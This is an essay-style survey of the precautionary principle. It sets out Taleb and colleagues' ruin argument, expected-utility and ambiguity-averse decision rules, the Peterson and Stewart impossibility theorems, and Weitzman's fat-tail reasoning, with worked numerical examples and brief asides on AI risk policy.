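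The two accounts of proportionality are fairly similar. Steel's procedure starts with a safety target, much as the Commission's starts with a chosen level of protection, and both allow many measures short of a ban. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* also treats precaution as a "continuous variable", with trade-offs between risks, and describes the principle as flexible rather than a prescribed formula.

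Consistency, however, has two meanings. Suppose regulators have banned one food preservative because it causes cancer and now ban a second on weaker evidence of the same danger. The second ban is consistent in the legal sense, because they treated similar products alike. But it fails Steel's test if food without the second preservative could cause as many deaths from poisoning and the evidence for this is just as good.

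Conversely, suppose regulators allow the first preservative with a warning label but ban the second, which is equally dangerous and has a harmless substitute. The ban passes Steel's test because it creates no new danger, but it is inconsistent in the legal sense unless regulators can explain why the two products deserve different treatment.

The Commission therefore guards against self-defeating precautions mainly by examining costs and benefits, which would include deaths from food poisoning. This examination is also broader than Steel's efficiency test, because regulators compare a measure with doing nothing as well as with other measures. They could reject the precaution that costs 9% of national income, which would pass Steel's tests. But the more they rely on numerical costs and benefits, the more they risk being paralyzed by uncertainty, which the meta-precautionary principle is meant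 to prevent.

Neither set of requirements works like a formula. In *The precautionary principle under EU law*, Donati argues for an interpretation that accepts several definitions and uses of the principle, organised around anticipating uncertain risks and then acting on them. The philosopher Klein, who follows Steel in treating the principle as a constraint on other rules, expects laws based on it to be less finely tuned than people would hope.

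Precautions are provisional and subject to review, so it matters who has to produce the evidence that might change them. The Commission allows regulators to assign that responsibility, including to the producer. Otherwise, a company whose product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise may deliberately avoid studying it, as the legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri argues in work described by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Under Steel's consistency test, such a company would benefit twice from its own ignorance, because the evidence against its product would stay weak while the company remained free to collect evidence about the costs of regulation.

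## The view that risks of ruin allow no weighing of costs

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) argues that anyone who proposes an action that might cause severe global harm should always bear the burden of proving, with near-certainty, that the action is safe. The risk analyst Nassim Nicholas Taleb wrote the paper with the philosopher Rupert Read, the mathematician Raphael Douady, and Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam, who study complex systems.

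They reserve the principle for harm that spreads through a whole system and can end in "total irreversible ruin", such as human extinction. This threshold is higher than Sunstein's or Gardiner's, and it leaves most dangers to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Above the threshold, they allow no weighing of costs, so their remedy is as absolute as the one in the Seas at Risk declaration.

Taleb and colleagues' principle also applies when the probability of harm is known, but maximin principles usually do not. Sunstein would spend $1.2 billion, plus a premium, to remove a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths. Taleb and colleagues would set no limit on spending to remove a one-in-a-million chance of extinction.

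### Ruin, spreading harm and fat tails

In probability theory, ruin is a loss from which there is no recovery. A gambler may recover from losing half his money, but not from losing all of it, because he then has nothing left to bet. Mathematicians call such an end point an absorbing barrier, because a process that reaches it stops there.

Harm is local if it stays near where it started and systemic if it can spread through everything connected to that place. A car crash does not cause crashes in other cities, but a person with an infectious disease can infect others, who can then infect more people.

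Taleb and colleagues combine this distinction with one about extreme events. Human weight is thin-tailed, since nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, while wealth is fat-tailed, since one person can be richer than the poorest two billion people combined. Thin-tailed losses accumulate from many small events, but a single fat-tailed loss can exceed all the others combined. More formally, the chance that several fat-tailed losses add up to more than some very large amount is almost the same as the chance that the largest alone exceeds it.

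Connections between the parts of a system tend to produce fat tails, because linked shocks can reinforce each other, while independent ones mostly cancel out. The paper's example is the 2008 financial crash. Banks had become more dependent on one another, but data going back to the 1980s looked so stable that economists called the period "the great moderation". Anyone who estimated the risk of a crash from those data would have missed the danger.

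The principle applies only when harm is both systemic and fat-tailed:

| | Local harm | Systemic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | Safe | Safe, but people should calculate the risks |
| Fat tails | Safe with rigorous risk management | The precautionary principle applies |

The authors also argue that doubts about scientific models justify more precaution. If losses follow a power law with an exponent of 2, doubling the scale of the uncertainty quadruples the chance of passing a distant threshold, so a 0.1% chance of ruin becomes 0.4%. With thin tails, the chance might rise from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰, which would still be negligible. On this view, someone who distrusts climate models should want stricter limits on emissions. But the argument assumes that the doubts widen the range of outcomes without changing the average outcome. That may be false if the doubts are about the only evidence of danger.

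### The repetition argument

The paper's main reason for refusing to weigh costs is that small risks of ruin accumulate. If each exposure to a danger has a probability *p* of causing ruin, and the exposures are independent, the chance of surviving *n* of them is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With a 1% risk per exposure, the chance of surviving 100 exposures is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The authors use a risk of one in 10,000, which only postpones the result:

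| Risk per exposure | Survive 10 | Survive 100 | Survive 1,000 | Survive 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | Almost 0 |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Someone who judges each exposure to risk separately may find every one reasonable and still be almost certain to end in ruin. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

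That conclusion depends on exposures continuing indefinitely without their risk falling. A society that runs a 1% risk of ruin ten times and then stops has a 90% chance of surviving. If it learns enough from each exposure to halve the risk of the next, its chance of surviving an endless series is about 98%. In general, ruin is certain in the long run only if the risks of the individual exposures add up to infinity.

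The calculation also treats the 1% as a chance that recurs with each use, like the odds in roulette, when it may reflect ignorance about whether the technology is dangerous. Suppose there is a 1% probability that a new technology will be fatal the first time anyone uses it, and that it is otherwise harmless. The chance of surviving 100 uses is then 99%, because surviving the first use shows that the rest are safe.

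The authors would reply that people too readily believe they are in this second situation. They compare a good safety record to surviving a round of Russian roulette with a revolver that has very many chambers. If the risk of ruin is one in 10,000 per exposure, a society has a 99% chance of getting through 100 exposures unharmed, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence of safety. Ruling out a risk that high with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 safe exposures, and running that trial would itself risk ruin.

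The repetition argument is therefore a good reason to judge a series of risks by its total. For example, a society that wanted to keep its total risk below 1% over 100 exposures would have to limit the risk from each exposure to about 1 in 10,000. But the argument does not show that a single exposure is as bad as certain ruin, or that no benefit could justify it.

### Infinite cost

The paper's second argument would apply even to a single exposure. It measures harm by how much is destroyed and for how long. On this measure, ruin is an infinite harm because it lasts forever. Multiplying an infinite harm by any probability above zero still gives an infinite expected harm. Potential gains, according to the paper, are "necessarily finite", so no gain can compensate for the risk.

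By the same measure, though, a permanent benefit would be infinite. If a society eradicates a disease, nobody will suffer from it again, and the paper does not explain why this gain should count only for a limited time when a loss counts forever. Humanity would probably not have lasted forever anyway, in which case the loss from extinction is enormous but finite.

Assigning ruin an infinite cost also makes it impossible to compare dangerous options. A plan with a 50% chance of ruin and a plan with a one-in-a-billion chance have the same infinite expected cost, although anyone would prefer the second. The authors advise changing the available choices so that ruin is no longer possible. This is sensible when it can be done, but people may have only dangerous options.

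The authors have a stronger argument when they say that destroying everything is more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it, since the survivors of a partial disaster can rebuild. This supports giving ruin great but finite weight, as Sunstein's premium does.

### Nuclear power and genetically modified crops

Taleb and colleagues use two technologies to show where the boundary lies. They accept that a nuclear accident can do great damage, but argue that scientists have studied the dangers extensively and that the harm from a limited number of plants would be far less than global. Governments can therefore decide by weighing costs and benefits. They would invoke the precautionary principle if nuclear power expanded so far that the harm might stop being local. They leave the question of how much is safe to "direct analysis" and add that stored waste needs separate attention because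 it can stay dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. In *Risky Business*, a shorter statement of the position, Read and Burnham say only that the principle would "possibly" stop nuclear power.

According to the 2014 paper, the principle applies to even small amounts of genetically modified crops because they can reproduce. A modified plant can cross with wild relatives, and nobody can then separate the new genes from the wild population. The crops also reach almost everyone through food. In the United States in 2014, almost 90% of corn and 94% of soybeans were genetically modified, and corn syrup, oil and starch are in many processed foods.

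Defenders of genetic modification often say it is no less natural than the breeding farmers have always done. The paper argues that breeding changes a crop gradually and in many places, so a harmful variety tends to die out locally before it spreads. Engineers can make a larger change, and growers can then plant the modified crop across whole regions within a few years. The paper compares this with the Irish potato famine, when a disease could destroy so much of the crop because farmers relied on so few varieties.

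The amount of a technology in use is therefore a poor guide to its danger. A small planting of modified crops may spread, while a small nuclear plant stays small. But the potato famine involved no genetic engineering, so much of the danger the authors describe comes from growing one variety everywhere. A government could limit that without banning modified crops.

### Acts with a tiny chance of ruin

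According to *Are some risks just too big to take?*, an article from Read's university, UEA, the principle covers any action that risks ruin, "no matter how small the risk". Critics object that almost every act has some chance of causing ruin. In Manson's example, a carbon tax leads to nuclear war. Even a minute probability of that outcome would be enough to forbid the tax, because multiplying it by an infinite harm gives an infinite expected harm.

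In a heading on their project page, *The Precautionary Principle*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues deny that their principle has anything to do with Pascal's wager. Their 2014 paper argues that some risks are practically zero. The earth has gone through trillions of small natural variations every day for 3 billion years without being destroyed, so nobody needs to worry that scratching their nose will end life. Crossing the road endangers only the person who crosses. In an interview quoted in Kling's *This is Nassim Taleb Week*, Taleb adds that a risk this small would be a problem if all of humanity had to take it, because humanity has a much longer life expectancy to lose than one person does.

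The natural record is good evidence about disturbances that have occurred many times, though it is weaker than it seems because people could only ever find themselves on a planet where life had survived. It provides no evidence about acts without a natural precedent, which include most political decisions as well as new technologies. Read relies on judgement for these. In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, he argues that doubts need grounds, so people can dismiss "mad threats", such as a vengeful giant pumpkin, without a formal test.

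Most people can dismiss the pumpkin, but if a threat counts as practically impossible once its probability is low enough, the principle has a threshold. The philosopher Huw Price proposes a graded threshold in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a piece prompted by public debate about AI. He argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. Under this rule, even a very small chance of extinction deserves attention, though a chance can still be small enough to ignore.

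### When refusing a technology is dangerous

Two of Sunstein's objections to strong precaution also apply here. Daily Maverick (2019), a South African news outlet, objects that precaution gives up benefits. Taleb and colleagues can reply that this loss is acceptable when the alternative is ruin, because lost benefits can be recovered. The second objection is harder to answer. The NESS (2014), a sceptics' website, argues that farmers without genetically modified crops would turn to riskier substitutes.

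The most common version of this objection concerns famine. The authors call this argument "deceitful" and compare it to urging poor people to play Russian roulette for money. They blame hunger on bad economic and agricultural policy, and say that the corn the United States turns into ethanol could feed two-thirds of a billion people. Scientists developed a modified "golden rice" to treat vitamin A deficiency, but the authors point to existing alternatives such as adding vitamins to food. Read similarly refuses to choose between modified crops and heavy pesticide use, and asks people to look for an option that avoids both dangers, such as organic farming.

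These replies work if the safer alternative exists and governments will adopt it. Better policy could feed more people, but banning modified crops does not produce that policy. Even so, a famine is usually local and recoverable, so by the paper's own reasoning it cannot outweigh a real risk of ruin.

The view that risks of ruin allow no weighing of costs is harder to defend if the technology would itself prevent ruin. Suppose a society faces a 0.1% chance of ruin every year, and a new technology would cut this to 0.01% but has a one-time 1% chance of causing ruin when introduced. Without the technology, the society has about a 90% chance of surviving the next 100 years. With it, the chance is about 98%. The argument that small risks of ruin add up when repeated then favours introducing the technology, because accepting the one-time risk removes most of the yearly risk.

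The authors distrust such interventions because they think a new measure against one danger is likely to create others. They prefer to remove whatever is causing the threat. That is good advice for greenhouse gases, which people can stop emitting, but it would not help against a large meteor impact, which the paper itself lists among possible causes of past mass extinctions. In such a case, both using and refusing the technology carry a risk of ruin, so a ban would fail Steel's consistency test if the evidence for the two dangers were equally strong. People who cared only about avoiding ruin would still have to estimate which risk was larger.

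### The disputed boundary

The authors say scientists can establish whether a danger is systemic by studying how the parts of a system are connected, without knowing exactly what might go wrong or how likely it is. Much of the criticism of the paper concerns whether they have done this for genetically modified crops. David Ropeik, who writes about risk perception, objects in Genetic Literacy Project's *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb’s odd views on GMOs* that none of the studies they cite points to ruin as they define it. The NESS sees no scientific reason to think transferred genes are inherently dangerous.

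The category "GMO" is also in dispute. Genetic Literacy Project's *Nassim Taleb’s Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped “GMO” pseudo-category* (2015) argues that it does not name a real group of organisms with shared risks. Taleb and his co-authors partly agree, calling the word deceitful on their project page and saying they mean transgenic organisms, which have received genes from other organisms. They maintain that these carry a different class of risk from conventionally bred ones.

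Taleb and his co-authors also reject the idea that only biologists can judge the matter, which they compare to asking a carpenter about the odds at roulette because the table is made of wood. Answering a reader's question about the paper, the statistician Andrew Gelman liked this comparison and was "generally sympathetic" to Taleb's perspective, though he did not agree with everything Taleb writes (Gelman 2015). But while a probabilist can calculate the effect of repeated exposure to a 1% risk, someone has to estimate that risk first, and only people who understand plants can say whether a given gene could cause a disaster.

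The critics are right that the paper conflates two claims, that a gene's effects may be systemic and that they may be ruinous. Evidence that a gene can spread supports only the first, since a gene could spread everywhere and do no harm. Showing a risk of ruin also requires a plausible way for the spreading gene to destroy ecosystems or the food supply, and for this the paper relies mostly on the limits of current knowledge.

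It can be unclear whether the principle applies even when nobody disputes the science, as with antibiotics. The paper places them outside the principle as long as their use stays local, but the resistance that builds up with each prescription from Sandin's surgeons can spread between hospitals and countries.

### What the authors have said about AI

The 2014 paper does not mention AI. Read discusses it briefly in his chapter on climate change, where he writes that he is "less bothered than some" by the possibility that AI will take over and eliminate humanity. He expects climate breakdown to come first. Powerful AI would need an energy-intensive, high-technology economy, which he thinks would either wreck the climate and collapse or have to shrink to avoid doing so. Either way, he expects robots to peak before they could plausibly threaten everyone.

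This is a forecast about which of two disasters will happen sooner, and Read himself argues against staking humanity's survival on forecasts. He partly concedes this when he says he would not want to "gamble too much" on climate being the gravest threat. Read and Burnham also criticise the "proactionary principle", whose supporters want people to accept risk to reach a new technological age, including an age of AI. They argue that continuing to take such risks would make ruin nearly certain.

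In a February 2026 interview, Taleb said he expected bankruptcies among software companies and warned investors that today's AI leaders might not be the ones to profit (Kniazhevich, 2026, *Black Swan's Nassim Taleb warns on software bankruptcies, more volatility*). A stock market crash can be systemic in the paper's sense, but investors and economies can recover from one, so these remarks do not settle whether he would apply the ruin principle to training AI models.

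## The view that expected-utility reasoning makes a special principle unnecessary

Taleb and colleagues think ordinary cost-benefit reasoning gives ruin too little weight, but many economists and decision theorists think it can weigh ruin correctly, which would make a precautionary principle unnecessary. Their standard is expected utility, which is expected value calculated with utilities. A utility measures how much an outcome matters, which may differ greatly from its monetary value.

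Suppose a project gains 20 units of utility if it goes well and loses 1,000 if it ends in catastrophe, while the status quo is worth 0. If the probability of catastrophe is 1%, the expected utility is 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 1,000, or +9.8, and the project should go ahead. At 2% it is −0.4, and the project should stop. So a fairly small chance of catastrophe is enough to stop the project without any special rule. Someone who thinks it is too lax to go ahead at 1% can argue that the loss is worse than 1,000 or more likely than 1%, and change the numbers.

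### Harsanyi, Musgrave and Bognar

The economist John Harsanyi made the best-known attack on maximin in a 1975 reply to Rawls. He imagined someone in New York with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one there and an excellent one in Chicago that she can take only if she flies. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so under maximin she must take the bad job, however safe flying is. Harsanyi thought a rational person would weigh the outcomes by their probabilities, using her own best judgement where she had no statistics.

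Gardiner's conditions exclude this example, because the odds of a crash are known and the traveller cares a great deal about the better job. But Harsanyi's challenge also applies to a rule limited to special cases. If the traveller should weigh the outcomes when she knows the odds precisely, it is strange for her to ignore everything except the crash once her information becomes a little too vague.

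Musgrave's charge that maximin implies infinite aversion to risk can be stated precisely. Economists often measure a person's aversion to risk by a number γ, which is 0 for someone who cares only about average income and higher for more cautious people. A person with income *x* has utility *x*^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or log *x* when γ is 1. The table shows how people with different values of γ would judge a gamble with a 99% chance of an income of 200 and a 1% chance of 50.

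| Aversion to risk (γ) | Certain income that would be just as good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 198.5 |
| 2 | 194 |
| 5 | 146 |
| 10 | 83 |
| Infinite | 50 |

Only the last person follows maximin, and she would give the same answer if the chance of the bad outcome were one in a billion. Everyone else in the table maximises expected utility, and some of them are very cautious. This suggests that expected-utility theory can already represent different degrees of caution. Sunstein replies that under uncertainty there are no odds to be averse to, but his reply does not rule this out.

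Caution can also come from concern for the people a catastrophe would hurt. Bognar (2011) argues in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Climate Change Policy?* that a principle taken from prioritarianism can capture the precautionary approach to climate change. Prioritarians think a benefit matters more morally when it goes to someone who is worse off. If the moral value of a life is the square root of its well-being, for instance, raising someone from 9 to 16 is worth as much as raising someone from 81 to 100. A policy that took a little from comfortable people to protect others from destitution could then be right even if it lowered average well-being.

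Like expected-utility reasoning, prioritarianism takes the drawbacks of precautions into account, and it provides a moral reason to give disasters extra weight. But it fits a ruined climate, whose survivors would be badly off, better than it fits human extinction, because people who are never born are not badly off in the same sense. Prioritarians also usually need probabilities to compare uncertain policies.

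### Probabilities revealed by choices

In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage offered a way to obtain those probabilities. He proved that if someone's preferences obey certain axioms, that person chooses as if maximising expected utility with a definite set of probabilities. An observer can find them by offering bets. Suppose a woman would rather win $100 if a dam fails than if she draws a red ball from an urn with 3 red balls in 100, but would choose the urn if it had 5 red balls. Her probability that the dam will fail is then between 3% and 5%. Milton Friedman followed Savage and rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, arguing that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event.

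If Friedman is right, the narrowed principles meant for uncertainty never apply. But a probability inferred from someone's bets need not rest on any evidence about what they are betting on. In 1937, John Maynard Keynes wrote that there was no scientific basis for calculating probabilities about some matters, such as the prospect of a European war or the price of copper in twenty years. The social theorist Jon Elster pointed out that one could get a political scientist to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but he doubted that anyone would think of acting on it.

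Sunstein makes the same point with an urn of 250 balls, some blue and some green, in an undisclosed proportion. An economist can infer a probability from whether a person accepts a bet on blue, but that probability measures the person's willingness to bet and does not measure the proportion of blue balls in the urn.

Suppose, for example, that experts can say only that the project with a possible loss of 1,000 has a probability of catastrophe between 0.1% and 5%. Someone who spreads her belief evenly over that range gets an average probability of 2.55% and an expected utility of about −6, so she stops the project. Someone who spreads it evenly over orders of magnitude, giving 0.1% to 0.2% as much weight as 2% to 4%, gets an average of about 1.25% and an expected utility of about +7, so she goes ahead. Both satisfy Savage's axioms and have the same evidence.

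Defenders of expected utility can answer that a decision must be made and that either choice implies a view about the odds. Anyone who stops the project acts as if the probability were above the break-even point of 1.96%, and it seems better to admit this than to hide it behind a principle. This is a good argument for stating the break-even point, but it does not help anyone judge whether the actual probability is above or below it.

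### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, argued in 1961 that sensible people do not always act as if they assigned probabilities to events. He described an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People choose between the first two bets below, then between the last two. A winning bet pays $100.

| Bet | Wins on | Chance of winning |
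|---|---|---|
| A | Red | 1/3 |
| B | Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

People commonly choose A over B and D over C, but no single set of probabilities fits both choices. Choosing A over B means treating red as more likely than black. C and D both win on yellow, but C also wins on red and D on black, so choosing D means treating black as more likely than red. This pattern violates Savage's sure-thing principle, the axiom that people should ignore any event that has the same result under both options.

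Ellsberg posed such questions informally, so his evidence for how common the pattern was is weak, but later researchers confirmed it. Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, reports strong evidence that people are averse to ambiguity, meaning that they dislike not knowing the probabilities. Ellsberg also found that several people who had been committed to the axioms kept to their choices after he explained the conflict, and he counted Savage among them. This makes it harder to dismiss the pattern as a simple mistake. Still, the experiment doesn't show whether people are right to choose this way.

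### Two foundations for worst-case reasoning

Ambiguity aversion and risk-avoidance, the two reasons for focusing on the worst case that the philosopher Lara Buchak distinguishes, each have their own formula.

An ambiguity-averse person who cannot settle on one probability distribution can keep a set of them, **P**, containing every distribution that she considers possible. Under maxmin expected utility, she values each option *f* by its expected utility under the least favourable distribution in the set,

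*V*(*f*) = min { *EU*ₚ(*f*) : *P* in **P** },

and chooses the option with the highest value. In Ellsberg's urn, this gives A a one-in-three chance of winning and B none, and gives D two in three and C one in three, which matches the common pattern. If **P** contains one distribution, the rule is the same as maximising expected utility. If it contains every possible distribution, the rule is the same as maximin. It therefore fills the gap between them that Harsanyi's challenge exposed, because a slight loss of confidence in the odds changes the result only slightly.

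Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, represents risk-avoidance with a function *r*, which shows how much a given chance of doing better counts. If an option has outcomes *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, from worst to best, with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its risk-weighted expected utility is

*u*(*x*₁) + *r*(*p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ)[*u*(*x*₂) − *u*(*x*₁)] + … + *r*(*p*ₙ)[*u*(*x*ₙ) − *u*(*x*ₙ₋₁)].

The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the chance of getting at least that much. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the result is ordinary expected utility. Buchak's example of a risk-avoidant person has *r*(*p*) = *p*². The project's worst outcome is −1,000, and there is a 99% chance of an improvement of 1,020, so its value to this person is −1,000 + 0.99² × 1,020, or about −0.3.

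| Rule | Probability of catastrophe | Value of the project | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1% | +9.8 | Go ahead |
| Risk-weighted expected utility, *r*(*p*) = *p*² | 1% | −0.3 | Keep the status quo |
| Maxmin expected utility | 0.1% to 5% | −31 | Keep the status quo |

The two cautious rules reject the project for different reasons. Better information could change the third result. If researchers narrowed the probability range to between 0.1% and 1%, the value would rise to +9.8. The second person already knows the probability exactly and still refuses. However, *r*(*p*) = *p*² gives a small probability of disaster only about twice its normal weight, so she would accept the project if the chance of catastrophe were below about 0.99%. In Sunstein's example of a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths, she would spend about $2.4 billion instead of $1.2 billion. This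 weighting gives a reason for his premium that does not depend on secondary losses, but it is far less cautious than maximin.

Buchak thinks a wide range of attitudes to risk is reasonable when people choose for themselves. When a choice affects someone else whose attitude is unknown, she proposes assuming that they are as risk-avoidant as anyone could reasonably be. Climate policy affects future people whose attitudes nobody can know, so she concludes that governments should accept very costly limits on human activity to reduce even a fairly small risk of disaster. She presents this as a cost-sensitive alternative to the precautionary principle, since a large enough benefit can still outweigh a bad worst case.

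Her argument fits catastrophes particularly well because attitudes to risk matter most in choices made only once. Over many small gambles, good and bad luck roughly cancel out, so cautious and bold people should mostly agree. The end of civilisation would not average out in this way, because no later gambles could offset the loss.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle because it identifies the ethical facts that should matter to the principle's defenders. This seems right, at least about climate change. People who want strong protection against a catastrophe are usually moved by how terrible it would be, and would still want that protection if scientists determined that its probability was exactly 1%. If so, Gardiner's condition that probabilities be unavailable excludes some of the cases his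 supporters care about.

Expected-utility theorists object that both attitudes lead to choices that are hard to defend. Suppose someone in Ellsberg's experiment chooses D over C, then learns that the ball is not yellow. Her bet on black or yellow is now a bet on black, with a chance of winning between 0 and two-thirds, while a bet on red has a chance of at least one-third. If she still applies maxmin expected utility, she will pay to exchange D for C. Yet she could have predicted this, because both bets win if the ball is yellow, so her choice matters only if it is not. Nehring (2016) admits that ambiguity aversion causes disconcerting difficulties with choices over time, but suggests that if the attitude is rational, they "may require getting used to".

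Risk-avoidance conflicts with the sure-thing principle too. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. No expected-utility calculation fits this pattern, which economists call the Allais paradox. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, notes that the mismatch between Savage's theory and what people do may have no bearing on what they should do. Buchak's theory, with *r*(*p*) = *p*², fits the pattern if $5 million is worth twice as much to someone as $1 million. That fit vindicates her theory, rather than showing that it describes a common mistake, only if the certainty of a good outcome is worth something in itself, which Buchak and her critics disagree about.

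### Peterson's impossibility theorems

*The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (Peterson 2006) proves two theorems meant to show that rejecting expected utility does not make room for precaution, because precautionary rules conflict with requirements much weaker than expected utility. The theorems concern outcomes that Peterson calls "fatal", meaning bad enough for the precautionary principle to apply. Neither theorem needs numerical probabilities, only judgements that one outcome is more likely than another.

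The first theorem concerns a rule under which people prefer the act less likely to be fatal, and are indifferent between acts that are equally likely to be fatal. Suppose one act has a 4% chance of killing a million people and a 1% chance of killing a thousand, and another has these chances reversed. Both have a 5% chance of a fatal outcome, so people following the rule must be indifferent between them. But Peterson also assumes that, other things being equal, it is better for a worse outcome to be less likely, so the second act must be preferable. A defender of precaution can avoid this contradiction by dropping the requirement of indifference.

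The second theorem is harder to avoid. It shows that no one can consistently accept all four of these conditions:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Precaution | If two acts could have equally bad fatal outcomes, neither negligibly unlikely, prefer the act whose fatal outcome is sufficiently less likely |
| Archimedes | If a good outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better one, some non-negligible reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it |
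| Dominance | Do not prefer an act if another does at least as well whatever happens |
| Total order | Rank all acts, without preferring them in a circle |

Suppose an excellent outcome is worth 20, a good one 10 and a fatal one −100. Act Y has a 60% chance of the excellent outcome, 38% of the good one and 2% of the fatal one. For act X, the chances are 49%, 50% and 1%. Both have an expected utility of 13.8, because X's smaller chance of the fatal outcome exactly offsets its smaller chance of the excellent one. The Archimedes condition requires a person to be indifferent between some pairs of acts like these. But if a 2% chance of a fatal outcome counts as sufficiently more likely than a 1% chance, the precaution condition requires her to prefer X.

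Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, accepts the logic of Peterson's argument but raises three objections to its premises. One is that Peterson's framework requires a list of possible outcomes, while many writers think precaution matters most under ignorance, when the list is incomplete. When manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons, for example, people did not expect them to damage the ozone layer.

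His second objection is that the Archimedes condition rules out what Peterson takes to be the idea behind precaution, that some outcomes are too bad for any benefit to outweigh. Anyone who holds that view will reject the condition, so the theorem cannot show that the view is irrational. Steel had also questioned the condition because, without numbers, any judgment that one change "exactly" offsets another seems arbitrary.

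Boyer-Kassem's third objection is that Peterson's precaution condition compares only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. He imagines a leaking nuclear plant and two ways to repair it. Suppose the first repair would kill the team only if one fault is present, which has a 10% chance. The second would kill them if any of five other faults is present, each with a 4% chance. The second repair is twice as likely to kill the team, but the condition recommends it because 4% is less than 10%.

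Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, replied that he could meet all three objections. Rush Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, then proved stronger versions of both theorems. He assumes that people find at least one act acceptable in any choice, but not that they can compare the likelihood of every pair of events or rank every pair of acts. He does not need dominance or total order, and in place of Archimedes he assumes only that, in at least one pair of acts, the act sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe is still acceptable. This assumption requires no exact offsetting, which answers Steel's objection. His version also counts every way in which an act could lead to its catastrophe, so it gives the right result in the nuclear plant case.

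Stewart's result makes the disagreement clear because his two remaining assumptions contradict each other almost directly. Either a larger chance of catastrophe is sometimes acceptable for the sake of other benefits, or it never is when the difference is large enough to count. Most people accept such trade-offs when they allow air travel or build dams, so the theorem is a serious problem for anyone who gives avoiding catastrophe absolute priority, as Taleb and colleagues do with ruin. It does not affect Sunstein's principle, which allows a precaution to be rejected if its cost is high enough. It also does not affect maximin, which violates the precaution condition because a person following it has no reason to prefer the safer of two acts with the same worst outcome.

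Stewart proposes combining trade-offs with precaution in two steps. People first discard any option that is not best under at least one of the probability distributions they consider possible, and then apply maxmin expected utility to the rest. The first step never changes the result of a choice between two options, but it can with three. Suppose one drug is worth 10 if an infection is bacterial and nothing otherwise, a second is worth 10 if it is viral and nothing otherwise, and a third is worth 4 either way. If the chance that the infection is bacterial could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, the third drug has the highest minimum expected value, at 4 compared with 1 for each of the others. But at any particular probability, one of the first two has an expected value of at least 5, so Stewart's rule excludes the third, even though an anxious patient might reasonably prefer it. Paul Bartha and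 his co-authors reverse the order, so that people first avoid catastrophe and only then maximise expected utility.

One of Stewart's examples of a decision under massive uncertainty is whether to slow AI research, which might help prevent human extinction or might delay great improvements in millions of lives. Slowing research and not slowing it could each be best under some distribution that people consider possible, and the cautious second step would then decide between them. The result would depend on which distributions people had included and whether they counted the dangers of delay as well as those of AI.

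### Weitzman's fat tails

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that cost-benefit analysis can require extreme precaution without any additional principle. His argument relies on fat tails, which Taleb and colleagues also use. If a loss ten times larger is always 100 times less likely, larger losses add less and less to the expected total. If it is only 10 times less likely, each tenfold increase adds as much as the one before, and the expected loss grows without limit.

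Farber explains why Weitzman thought the second case common. Extreme events rarely appear in the data, so nobody can estimate how quickly their probability falls as they get more extreme. Even if the true distribution has a thin tail, uncertainty about its spread makes the tail fat for practical purposes. Suppose a quantity follows a bell curve with a known average. If its standard deviation is also known, the chance of a result more than five standard deviations above average is about one in 3.5 million. If someone has to estimate it from four observations, with no other information about it, the chance of a result more than five estimated standard deviations above average is about one in 270.

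Weitzman combined this with a common assumption about utility, that each further loss of income hurts more as people approach having nothing. The expected harm from climate change may then have no upper limit, and society should pay almost anything to reduce it. On this account, economists who found only modest emissions cuts worthwhile erred by leaving out the tail, and the remedy is a better cost-benefit analysis.

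William Nordhaus, whose own models had supported gradual cuts, replied that the result depends on special assumptions, namely that the tail is fat enough and that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. If even the end of civilisation is a finite loss, expected harm is finite too. He also argued that societies can learn about a developing disaster and respond before the worst happens. Pindyck showed that if the harm has a limit, a fat tail does not necessarily justify more spending than a thin one. He also pointed out, much as Sunstein did about maximin, that no society can spend nearly everything on each of several possible catastrophes.

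Weitzman accepted that a calculation needs some upper limit on losses to give a usable answer, but the answer then depends on that limit. In the fat-tailed example above, raising the limit tenfold always adds the same amount to the expected loss. Two analysts with the same data can recommend very different policies if one sets the limit at $10 trillion and the other at $1,000 trillion. Cost-benefit analysis therefore needs, as inputs, the strict ethical and empirical judgements that critics find missing from the precautionary principle.

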